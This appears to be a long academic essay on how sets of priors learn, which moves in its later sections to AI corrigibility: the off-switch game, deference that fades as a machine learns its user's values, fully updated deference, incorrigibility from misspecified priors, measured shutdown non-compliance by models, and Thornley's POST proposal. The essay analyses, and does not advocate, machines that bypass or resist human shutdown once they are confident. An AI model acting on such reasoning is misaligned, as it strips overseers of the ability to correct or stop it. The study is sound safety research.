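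For example, a prior with t = 0.9 and s = 1,000,000 still gives heads a probability of 0.8996 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Any one of these priors would eventually converge on the true bias, and any two of them would merge. But after any finite number of tosses, the set still contains priors that have hardly changed, so the agent still has a preference gap between a bet on heads and any sure sum between 0 and 1.

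Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no view on how the frequency of heads should change her opinions. Vallinder replies that the problem extends beyond strange coins. Joyce uses sets because he thinks beliefs should not go beyond the evidence, so the set should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, that is nearly all of them. Principles such as matching one's probabilities to known chances don't help much, since people rarely know the chances. Deferring to experts doesn't help much either, because experts face the same difficulty and the agent would have to learn about their expertise. Vallinder concludes that such an agent would have a range from 0 to 1 for every proposition that her evidence neither proves nor refutes. She would therefore have a preference gap about almost any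 bet worth considering.

Vallinder concedes that this counts against Joyce's demand to include every prior, but not against using sets of priors in general. That seems right, because an agent with a single stubborn prior also learns very slowly but does learn eventually, and nobody has to adopt such a prior. Joyce's view, however, requires the agent to include all the stubborn priors at once.

### Leaving some priors out

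Vallinder proves that the agent can't solve this problem by keeping only priors that start with a probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8 and give some weight to every interval of biases. Joyce mentions a version of this remedy, which is to exclude extreme priors, without endorsing it. Whatever the data, for any value between 0.2 and 0.8, some permitted prior ends up at exactly that value. For example, after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the prior with s = 1,000,000 and t = 0.7002 ends up at 0.7. The range therefore never becomes narrower than 0.2 to 0.8, and it can become wider. After 1,000 heads in a row, it runs from 0.2 almost to 1.

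Vallinder suggests that learning would be possible if the agent kept only Beta distributions whose two parameters differ by at most a factor of m. This appears to be a mistake, because the condition keeps the starting probability t between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1) but puts no limit on s, so the construction in the theorem still applies.

Bradley attributes the problem to the stubborn priors rather than the extreme ones. With an upper limit on s, the set becomes Walley's model, in which the gap about the coin does close, even though t may take any value between 0 and 1. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains how this set differs from the set of all priors. Both leave the probability of the next outcome completely open, but Walley's set doesn't represent complete ignorance about the underlying chances. As an example of what the agent does know,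 Bradley points out that if the order of the tosses doesn't matter, the probability of one head and one tail in the next two tosses cannot exceed ½.

Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argued in 2019 that people who adopt sets of priors to avoid arbitrary beliefs can't then leave out compatible ones. Bradley answers that an agent could require that a given body of evidence raise her lowest probability to at least a chosen figure. For example, if she requires it to be at least 0.4 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, s can be at most 250. Bradley thinks the choice of figure depends on how much risk of error she accepts. This is a sensible answer, but it means that how long her gap lasts depends on her attitude to risk as well as on the coin.

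Another approach is to discard priors that fit the evidence badly. The simplest version drops any prior that gave the evidence less than some fixed probability. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives and that the rule may eliminate every prior. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the agent applies it after each toss. A very stubborn prior near 0.85 gives heads a probability of about 0.85 and tails about 0.15, so it passes every time, and her range stays at about 0.1 to 0.9. If she instead learns the sequence of 1,000 tosses all at once, every prior over the bias fails, because none gives that sequence a probability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

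A test like Epstein and Schneider's, which compares each prior with the best-fitting one, avoids both problems if the agent applies it to the whole record. With α = 0.001, her range after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is about 0.44 to 0.56. That is narrow enough to close a gap at a sure 0.6 but not one at a sure 0.55. The gap at 0.55 would close after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

Vallinder's deeper objection is that any such rule discards priors that the evidence has not refuted, and so goes beyond the evidence. This is a serious problem for Joyce, but it need not be one for an agent who uses a set of priors only because she is undecided.

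*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) leaves the set of probabilities unchanged but adds higher-order confidence about which of them better describe the process. It argues, partly on the basis of a conjecture, that this removes inertia at the highest levels of confidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, for instance, an agent might be much more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6. If larger stakes call for more confidence, as Hill proposes, she could then form a preference about a small bet on the coin while still having a preference gap about a large one.

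All of these remedies work, when they do, because some priors predicted the tosses better than others. They would do nothing for the official.

### Building a new set at each date

So far, the agent has started with one set of priors and updated each of them. Organizations often build a new set instead. A retailer, for example, re-estimates demand every few months and puts a new margin of uncertainty around the estimate. In *The Price of Relearning*, Yanç (2026) contrasts this with updating each prior in the old set, and uses the term "ambiguity provenance" for how a set depends on when it was formed.

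In Yanç's simplest example, a state is either high or low, and the agent's range for the probability of "high" is 0.3 to 0.7. She then gets a signal of "high" that is right 80 percent of the time. Updating every prior in the range gives a new range of 0.63 to 0.90. If she instead updates only her central estimate, from 0.5 to 0.8, and builds a new range around it, she gets 0.7 to 0.9. She can take a sure 0.3 or a bet that wins 1 if the state is high and loses 1 if it is low. At worst, the bet is worth 0.26 under the first updated range and 0.4 under the second. An agent who judges by the worst case therefore plans to take the sure 0.3 if she plans with the first range, but takes the bet if she builds the second when the signal arrives.

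The conflict is milder under the unanimity rule. The agent has a gap if she inherits her range and prefers the bet if she rebuilds it. Her preference cannot reverse outright when one set of priors contains the other, because any preference shared by every prior in the larger set is also shared by every prior in the smaller one.

Here rebuilding closes a gap, but it can also keep one open. Yanç analyzes an agent who estimates an unknown quantity with normally distributed errors and always draws her range a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of her estimate. When her standard deviation halves, a rebuilt range also halves, but an inherited range shrinks to a quarter. Suppose a retailer estimates customers' price sensitivity at 3.0, and her standard deviation has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2. If she uses two standard deviations, the inherited range is 2.8 to 3.2 and the rebuilt one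 is 2.6 to 3.4. If a price cut pays only when expected sensitivity is above 3.3, the retailer prefers not to cut the price under the inherited range but has a gap under the rebuilt one.

In the coin example, the difference can become large. Suppose an agent resets her range after every toss to a 95 percent confidence interval around the observed frequency. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the interval is about 0.50 to 0.70, so she has a gap at a sure sum of 0.55. Walley's model with s = 2 would already have closed that gap. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, her interval is 0.57 to 0.63, and her gap closes too. But if the sure sum equals the coin's true bias, her probability of having a gap stays at about 95 percent after any large number of tosses, whereas in Walley's model it falls towards zero.

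Yanç proves that rebuilding and inheriting can rarely be made to agree. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds under every prior by the same factor, so an inherited range keeps the same ratio between its highest and lowest odds. In the two-state example, that ratio is 5.4 both before and after the signal, while the rebuilt range has a ratio of only 3.9. A rule that draws a band around the current estimate matches inheritance for all possible evidence only if the band always has the same width on the log-odds scale. Yanç calls this "no free shrinkage". Most statistical methods narrow the band as data accumulate, which amounts to replacing the old set with a different one.

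Yanç calls the resulting loss the Price of Relearning: the value of the best plan the agent could have committed to at the start minus the value of what she ends up doing, both judged by her original set. After the signal in the two-state example, she gives up a sure 0.3 for a bet worth 0.26 under the original set, a loss of about 0.04. Yanç does not claim that the original set was better informed, so this loss measures inconsistency and not necessarily error. When rebuilding only widens her range, an agent who follows the unanimity rule can avoid the loss by keeping to her earlier plan whenever she has a gap.

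Rebuilding may also slow learning. In Yanç's pricing model, a manager who guards against the worst case sets a lower price when her range for customers' price sensitivity is wider. Sales at a lower price reveal less about that sensitivity, so her uncertainty falls more slowly and her next range is wider than it would have been. Yanç estimated the size of the effect from sales records for three brands of orange juice at 83 stores. By the end of the records, the rebuilt ranges were typically 1.6 to 2.2 times as wide as the inherited ones. In simulations based on the same records, rebuilding reduced both revenue and information. These results are about the model, since the stores never tried the two methods.

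There is another way to keep uncertainty from disappearing, which is to expect the unknown quantity to change. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, train trading policies on simulated markets whose average return the policy cannot see. If the simulator fixes that average at the start of each run, the policy gradually infers it and bets more and more heavily on its estimate. If the average drifts during the run, new uncertainty offsets what the policy learns, and the amount of uncertainty stays constant. (These policies have one prior and therefore no gaps. "Ambiguity" here means the variance of their estimate.)

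Mueller and colleagues then tested both policies on a market whose average return switched from high to low partway through. The policy trained with a fixed average adjusted slowly because returns from before the switch influenced its estimate long afterwards. The other policy reduced its investment much faster and did better over the whole run. It had earned less before the switch, though, because it never relied fully on an estimate that was correct until then.

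## A machine unsure what its user wants: deference that fades

An agent can also be uncertain about what someone else values. Some AI researchers hope to use this uncertainty to keep machines under human control, because a machine that doesn't know exactly what its user wants may have a reason to defer to her. Deferring here means letting her decide whether the machine acts or is switched off. But a user's values are facts the machine can learn about, so the evidence that closes belief-based gaps may also remove the machine's reason to defer.

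### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled a robot that aims only to maximize a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what gives her utility. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting while she either allows it or switches the robot off. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

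The game belongs to a family that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines. In these games a human and a robot receive identical payoffs, but only the human knows the parameters of the reward function. ("Inverse reinforcement learning" means inferring goals from behavior.)

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines in detail an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Rob, a robot assistant, could book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob considers every value the hotel could have for her, from −40 to 60, equally likely. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, Alice approves whenever the hotel has a positive value for her. The probability of this is 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

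In general, the gain from deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The first term is the expected value when Alice makes the choice, and the second is the best Rob can do alone. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever Rob thinks the hotel could be either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's principle about free information, since Rob learns from Alice's decision whether U is above or below zero. When booking looks good on average, the gain equals the expected loss that Alice's veto prevents, which here is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

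Now suppose Rob learns more about Alice but its average estimate stays at 10. If the range narrows to −5 to 25, asking is worth about 10.4, so the gain is only 0.4. If the range narrows to 5 to 15, asking and booking are both worth 10, so the gain is zero. Rob still doesn't know exactly how much Alice would like the hotel, but it is now sure she would approve.

Rob has one prior and one utility function, so its preferences among booking, asking and doing nothing are complete, and it has no preference gap at any stage. Evidence reduces its incentive to defer by the same mechanism that closes a belief-based gap. A belief-based gap requires priors that give the hotel expected values of opposite signs, whereas Rob has a reason to ask because it considers both positive and negative values possible. In both cases, the effect disappears once evidence has moved all these values to the same side of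 zero.

### When the user can be wrong

If Alice never errs, the gain from asking her can fall to zero but not below, so Rob never has a reason to avoid her decision. If she sometimes answers wrongly, asking can be worse than acting without her. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth to her. In the original example, asking is then worth 18(1 − ε) − 8ε, or 18 − 26ε. This is more than 10, the value of acting without asking, as long as she errs less than 31 percent of the time. As Rob learns more about her preferences, asking remains worthwhile only at lower error rates.

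| Possible values of the hotel | Book at once | Ask a user who never errs | Gain from asking | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 3.8% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

The last row is Neth's own example. Rob is 90 percent confident that Alice would like the hotel, and an error rate of just over 1 percent is enough to make it book without asking. Errors could arise if Rob mishears Alice, or if she lies or deceives herself about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case where Rob is confident enough not to defer.

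Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed a human who is more likely to err when little is at stake. Their own example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, which should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her, and its slope π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to that value. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done. The second term is the loss from deferring if she overruled the robot at random. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and so does the first term, but the second term remains as long as she might make a mistake, so a robot that is sure of a fallible human's values prefers to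 bypass her.

Even a robot that always wants more information may not want to defer. Suppose Alice errs 2 percent of the time in Neth's example. Asking her and doing what she says is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's principle covers hearing the answer but not deferring, because deferring also means giving up the option of ignoring the answer.

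Neth accepts that a machine with good reason to think its user has made a mistake is rational, from its own point of view, not to obey her, but points out that this is reassuring only if the machine's prior is sensible. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to get the machine's values exactly right. If deference depends on the prior over human values, they have to get that prior right instead, which may be just as hard. Russell has imagined a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. With a confident enough prior and a small chance of misunderstanding people, such a machine would go ahead without asking.

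People can also choose rationally but lack information that the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a machine assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown for this reason. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less.

Any loss of utility from asking has a similar effect to the risk of error. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if communication reduces utility at all, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. If a question reduced Alice's utility by half a unit, Rob would stop asking at a range of −5 to 25. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values her supervisory role should not penalize the machine for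 sending her messages.

### Learning uses up the reason to ask

The incentive to defer tends to fall with any kind of evidence about the user. Suppose Rob observes some evidence e before deciding whether to ask Alice, who never errs. The gain from asking is then

E[max(U, 0) | e] − max(E[U | e], 0).

Averaged over everything Rob might observe, the first term equals its original value, E[max(U, 0)]. By Good's principle, the second averages to at least its original value, max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking, and therefore Rob's reason to defer, cannot rise on average. A particular observation may raise it, for example if Rob is nearly sure that Alice would like the hotel and then finds out that she complained about a similar one.

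Deference therefore erodes more dependably than a belief-based gap closes. Nothing like dilation can happen to Rob's incentive, because Rob has only one prior.

The erosion can also be fast, since a single yes-or-no fact can remove most of the gain from asking. Suppose Rob can learn from Alice's old travel reviews whether the hotel is worth more or less than 10 to her. If it is worth more, he books it, for an average value of 35. If it is worth less, the average is −15 and he does nothing. His expected value is therefore 17.5 if he reads the reviews, compared with 18 if he asks Alice. Once he has read them, asking her adds only 0.5, down from the original 8, and an error rate of 2 percent is more than enough to cancel that.

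Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns a human's values from her orders. At each step she orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. If the robot's estimate of her values converges on the truth, the probability that it obeys converges on the probability that her order was the best one. In their simulations, obedience declines until the robot follows only optimal orders. They regard this as a benefit when the robot's model is right, because the robot then serves her better than one that always obeys. They also prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

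*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reports a similar decline for pairs of robots that use Bayes' rule to learn what their human supervisor wants from noisy observations of her. The robots become certain of what she wants, and if she isn't perfectly rational, they eventually lose their corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction.

A designer could try to preserve the machine's deference by keeping it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, for instance by making it treat what it learns about its user as noisier than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this for a robot serving an unknown customer. The robot had a stronger incentive to defer, but it served the customer less well, especially when it had more actions to choose from. It performed best when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Preserving deference this way therefore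 gives up some of the benefit of learning.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, believe that a capable machine would resist shutdown even before it had learned its users' values. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with an example in which a machine gives each of three utility functions a 1/3 probability of being the correct one. No single outcome does well under all three. The machine also believes that the humans, left to themselves, would bring about an outcome that does fairly well under the correct function, whichever it is.

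The machine starts to optimize the first function and sees its programmers approaching the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and that each of the other two is right with probability ½. It now has to decide whether to let the programmers switch it off.

Some invented numbers show why it might agree. Suppose that optimizing one of the two remaining functions would achieve 100 if that function is correct and 0 if it isn't, so guessing is worth 50. A compromise would achieve 50 under either. The humans would achieve 70 under the correct one. Shutting down is then the best of these options. The machine is a better optimizer than they are, but they know what to aim for. (Arbital notes that the argument fails if a compromise is good enough. If the two possible goals were making paperclips and making staples, a machine that made half of each would probably do better than humans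 by either standard.)

But the machine can also resist shutdown, study the humans until it has learned all it can, and then optimize whatever the evidence supports. If it expects to identify the correct function with probability r, this option has an expected value of 100r, which is more than 70 whenever r is above 0.7. In such cases the machine would rather learn from people than obey them. Obeying lets people use what they know about their own values to achieve 70, but a machine that learns what they know and stays on can achieve 100.

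A machine that expects to act on its own conclusions eventually has a reason to protect itself even before any of this learning happens. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore more worrying than the gradual decline in deference that Milli and colleagues describe, because it implies that even a very uncertain machine may not defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. In their model, the robot learns about the human's values only from her decision about the off switch. They note that if the robot has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

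*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) includes Russell's and Yudkowsky's replies to the argument. Russell replied that "keep observing" is an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. He said that unless the machine is certain how the humans will respond, it should announce that it plans to keep observing and give them a chance to switch it off.

This reply works if the machine trusts the humans' decision. In the example with invented numbers and r close to 1, however, the machine believes that staying on is worth nearly 100 to the humans and that shutting down is worth 70. If they press the switch anyway, it can conclude either that they have made a mistake, which violates the theorem's assumption of a rational human, or that it has overestimated r, which is consistent with that assumption. Its conclusion depends on its prior, particularly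 on how much probability it gave to being badly wrong about what people want.

### Does a machine that knows its user's values need to defer?

If Rob has correctly learned that the hotel is worth between 5 and 15 to Alice, it loses nothing by not asking, because she would have approved. Some defenders of the uncertainty approach therefore see no problem with deference that fades. A machine has a reason to be careful while it is still learning people's values, and once it has learned the right ones it can do what people want without waiting for permission. Russell argued in his exchange with Yudkowsky that the alarming examples depend on a prior that gives people's actual values zero probability. He added that if a machine's values were slightly wrong but people still got at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had, it would probably do far better for them than they could do unaided.

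This defence is correct if the learning succeeds, but that requires a procedure that arrives at the right values given enough evidence. Anyone with such a procedure would have little need for an off switch. The switch is there in case the learning goes wrong, and a machine that has become confident in the wrong values won't defer. Yudkowsky told Russell that every learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. He did not prove this, but the argument about deference depends only on the much weaker claim that errors are possible.

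A more modest defence is that the machine may take a long time to learn everything it can, and its uncertainty could keep it cautious in the meantime. The theorems about the merging of opinions don't establish how long merging takes, so this defence could hold for years. It could also fail quickly, as it does when Rob reads Alice's reviews, and Yudkowsky's argument about foresight suggests that a capable machine may stop deferring before it has finished learning.

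According to *Astral Codex Ten*, the central question in the two men's disagreement is whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected. This could happen if the machine starts with a prior that rules out the truth, or if it can't infer people's values from the available evidence.

### A prior that rules out the truth

Suppose the hotel is really worth −30 to Alice, but Rob's prior allows only values from 5 to 15. Rob also assumes that any answer has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. Alice refuses the hotel. A refusal has the same 2 percent probability under every value in Rob's range, so by Bayes' rule Rob's beliefs about the hotel don't change. Rob estimates that asking and obeying is worth 9.8 and booking is worth 10, so Rob books, and would still book after ten refusals in a row.

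Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it calculates a value of 2 or 54, which is more than the safe action's 1. If θ is 1, which happens along with the error 5 percent of the time, the risky action is really worth −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever she does.

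Adding an off switch that the machine can ignore doesn't help. Carey's machine is uncertain about θ and has the correct prior over it, but it ignores the shutdown order whichever value θ takes. Forcing the machine to obey the order restores a positive value of 0.9, unless the machine can avoid the state in which humans can give it. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorem is no substitute for a working switch, because the theorem assumes that the machine's posterior is correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make machines accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty. It adds that the theorem assumes a machine that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and that nobody yet knows how to build one.

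Broader models reduce the risk. Milli and colleagues tested robots with the wrong list of features a human might care about. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and still learned to do better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

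A person who heard ten refusals in a row would probably suspect that she had missed something. Bayes' rule doesn't produce that suspicion unless the prior already includes the missing possibility, but a designer can add a separate test. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey its first ten orders and check how many it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. With the estimation method they used, a robot with the right features should almost always follow such an order. If the rate was low, the robot concluded that features were missing and kept obeying. It did better than a robot without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The test is a useful safeguard against missing features, but as Carey points out, a system protected against some errors in its model can still resist correction when it has others.

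### Values that behavior cannot reveal

A machine can remain uncertain after it has seen everything and still have no reason to ask. Suppose Alice always chooses expensive hotels. She may enjoy them, in which case this one is worth 30 to her, or she may choose them out of habit and regret the expense, in which case it is worth −10. Rob gives each explanation a probability of ½, so booking has an expected value of 10. If Alice would behave the same way in either case, the two values form an identified set, and watching her for longer won't change Rob's probabilities. Asking won't help either, because she would approve in both cases. Rob therefore books the hotel without asking, while still unsure whether it is good for her.

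So a machine that is uncertain about its user's values will defer to her only if it also expects her decision to reflect what it doesn't know. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly requires that the machine's uncertainty be well calibrated and that the human's interventions be a rational enough signal of the true objective.

Arbital considers giving the machine uncertainty it can't resolve by learning, so that it never fully updates. But the machine defers because it expects humans to act well by the correct values, and if they do, it can learn those values by watching them. If their behavior reveals nothing about the values, humans have no advantage over the machine, so it has no reason to defer. A machine with a single prior then averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as though it had one fixed utility function. Russell agrees that a machine with no prospect of further information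 could simply maximize the average.

Some failures of identification are harmless. Benavoli and colleagues point out that observing someone's preferences can never reveal her exact utility function, because many functions produce the same ranking. That does no harm if the machine only has to choose among options she has ranked. Failures are harmful when her choices don't show what is good for her. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the standard models of how behavior reflects preferences are much simpler than the real relationship, so they may lead to unsound conclusions about what people value. A machine using one of these models might infer that Alice enjoys expensive hotels without allowing for the possibility that she chooses them out of habit.

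### If the machine had a set of priors

If Rob had a set of priors instead of a single one, it would have preference gaps, but that alone wouldn't weaken its deference to a user who never errs. Suppose Rob has two priors for the hotel's value, one uniform from −40 to 60 and the other uniform from −60 to 40.

| Option | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
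| Ask Alice | 18 | 8 |

Under the unanimity rule, Rob has a preference gap between booking and doing nothing, but it prefers asking to both. The preference for asking holds for any set of priors that each give some probability to values above zero and some to values below it, because the off-switch theorem applies to each prior separately.

If Alice sometimes errs, having a set of priors instead of one makes more difference as Rob learns. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and the two priors now cover −5 to 25 and −40 to 60. Asking is worth 9.3 under the first and 15.4 under the second, while booking is worth 10 under both. Rob therefore has a preference gap between asking and booking and can do either, whereas a machine with only the first prior would have booked. A designer could add the rule that Rob asks whenever he has no preference.

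This rule would protect deference for as long as the gap lasted. If Rob updates prior by prior and the two priors merge on a clearly positive value, as they would for a coin, the gap closes and Rob books without asking. The gap could last if Alice's wishes changed from trip to trip in ways that Rob could not learn, like the urns with a new administrator for every draw. It could also last in the case where Rob can't tell enjoyment from habit. If Rob's probability that Alice enjoys expensive hotels ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the hotel's expected value ranges from −6 to 26. Watching her never narrows that range, so Rob's gap between booking and doing nothing is permanent, whereas a machine with a single prior averages over the possibilities.

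Persistent ambiguity could therefore keep Rob cautious where a single prior would not. But the caution would come from the rule about what to do in a gap, and the gap would only determine when that rule applied. The rule would also make Rob less useful, because Rob would keep asking, or doing nothing, in cases where no answer could help.

A set of priors also gives a machine a new reason not to ask. Neth argues that machines may fail to defer because they don't always value learning, and gives imprecise probabilities as one cause. As with the fair coin, learning can open a gap here. Suppose that both of Rob's priors give a 75 percent chance that the hotel is worth 20 to Alice and a 25 percent chance that it is worth −20. Booking then has an expected value of 10 under both. But under the first prior Alice always says what she wants, while under the second she is so polite that she always says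 the opposite. If she says yes, the hotel is worth 20 under the first prior and −20 under the second. If she says no, the values swap.

Whatever she says, her answer therefore widens the expected value from exactly 10 to a range of −20 to 20. If Rob chooses by the worst case after hearing her, it does nothing and gets 0, so it would give up as much as 10 beforehand to avoid hearing the answer. Asking and then obeying her is worth 15 under the first prior and −5 under the second, so a Rob that follows the unanimity rule has a preference gap between asking and booking. Real disagreements about what people mean are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that the priors in the set must roughly agree on how to interpret the user before deference is safe.

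Neth gives two other reasons why a machine might not value learning. One is a kind of risk aversion that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, including being misled by true evidence. The other is that the machine may be unsure it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that understood its own hardware would know that its updating can go wrong. Any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. So no theorem can guarantee that such machines will defer, but this doesn't establish how often they would refuse to learn. Neth thinks those who promise provably beneficial AI should have to show that refusals would be rare.

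Benavoli and colleagues argue that the machine can use ordinary Bayesian learning with a single prior to learn about a person whose preferences are incomplete, so the machine itself doesn't need a set of probabilities. They think the unrealistic assumption is that the person has a single utility function.

People who train AI systems often show human raters two answers and require them to pick the better one, even if they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues model a rater who has two utility functions and weighs them slightly differently each time she has to choose. Her choices sometimes reverse, so she looks error-prone to the machine even though she is rational. A machine that is certain of its estimate then has a reason to bypass her. If she can instead say that she can't compare the options, and the machine learns both of her utility functions, then no alternative to deferring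 to her is better under both functions, provided she makes no errors.

Suppose Rob has learned everything about Alice. The new hotel is worth 20 by one of her utility functions and −10 by the other, while her usual hotel is worth 0 by both. If Rob asks her, she keeps the usual hotel, because the new one isn't better by both functions. Asking therefore gives 0 and 0, and booking the new hotel gives 20 and −10. If Rob applies the unanimity rule to her two utility functions, it has a preference gap between asking and booking, even though it has one prior and no uncertainty. Rob has taken on this gap from Alice's tastes. More evidence about her cannot close it while those tastes stay the same, but the gap doesn't make Rob prefer to leave the decision to her.

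## An agent with no preference about when it is shut down

A machine that accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want may stop accepting it once it has learned enough. Another approach is to give the machine tastes that leave it with no preference about when it is shut down. Because this preference gap comes from tastes, it might last however much the machine learns.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is hard because, as in the off-switch game, most goals give an agent a reason to keep running. Current systems usually stop when told to, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tested how seven recent models responded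 to requests to stop that were inserted into records of agents' work. The models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of software tasks and 3.6 percent on another, where the worst model reached 11.7 percent. Some kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine. But on the tasks with the most non-compliance, the most common stated reason was suspicion of the request, not a desire to run for longer.

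Thornley proves a simple theorem about why complete preferences make the shutdown problem harder. Suppose an agent with complete preferences prefers earning $2 before a late shutdown to earning $1 before a late shutdown, and a third option ends in an early shutdown. If the agent is indifferent between the early option and the late $1, it must prefer the late $2 to the early option. If it is indifferent between the early option and the late $2, it must prefer the early option to the late $1. So it must have a preference between the early option and at least one of the late ones, which may give it a reason to delay or hasten its shutdown. A preference gap avoids this, because the agent can still lack a preference between two options after one of them is slightly improved.

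### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a set of preference gaps for agents. A trajectory is one possible run of an agent from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. The preferences make the agent useful, and the gaps are meant to stop it from caring when it shuts down.

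Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. An indifferent agent may also choose at random, so identifying a preference gap still requires the small-improvement test. This definition gives engineers something they can train and measure, but it doesn't explain why the agent chooses at random.

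Most human preference gaps are local, meaning that a large enough change closes them. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint-chocolate-chip ice cream. They still choose at random when the shop runs out of chocolate chips, but they would reliably choose pistachio over mint with raisins. POST requires global gaps, which no improvement or worsening can close. An agent that wants only paperclips would have to lack a preference between making one paperclip before an early shutdown and making a billion before a late one. Thornley sees no reason why preference gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size.

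### A model with paperclips

A small model, which is an illustration and not Thornley's own, shows what a global gap requires. Suppose there are only two lengths, short and long, and the agent values a trajectory with n paperclips as follows:

u(short, n) = n + c

u(long, n) = n

The constant c is the value of stopping early, measured in paperclips. The agent permits every c in some set and follows the unanimity rule. (With more than two lengths, it would need a constant for each.)

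The agent prefers whichever of two same-length trajectories has more paperclips, because c cancels out. The difference in utility between a short trajectory with s paperclips and a long one with l is s + c − l. The agent prefers the short one only if every permitted c is above l − s, and the long one only if every permitted c is below it. If c can be any number, neither condition holds, and the agent satisfies POST. Its utility functions must then include one on which stopping early is worth a billion paperclips and another on which it is a billion paperclips worse than continuing. A machine could be designed this way, though it would be strange in a person.

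Updating on evidence does not change the set of permitted constants, so no evidence gives the agent a preference between a particular short trajectory and a particular long one. The same is true of any sure outcomes between which it has no preference.

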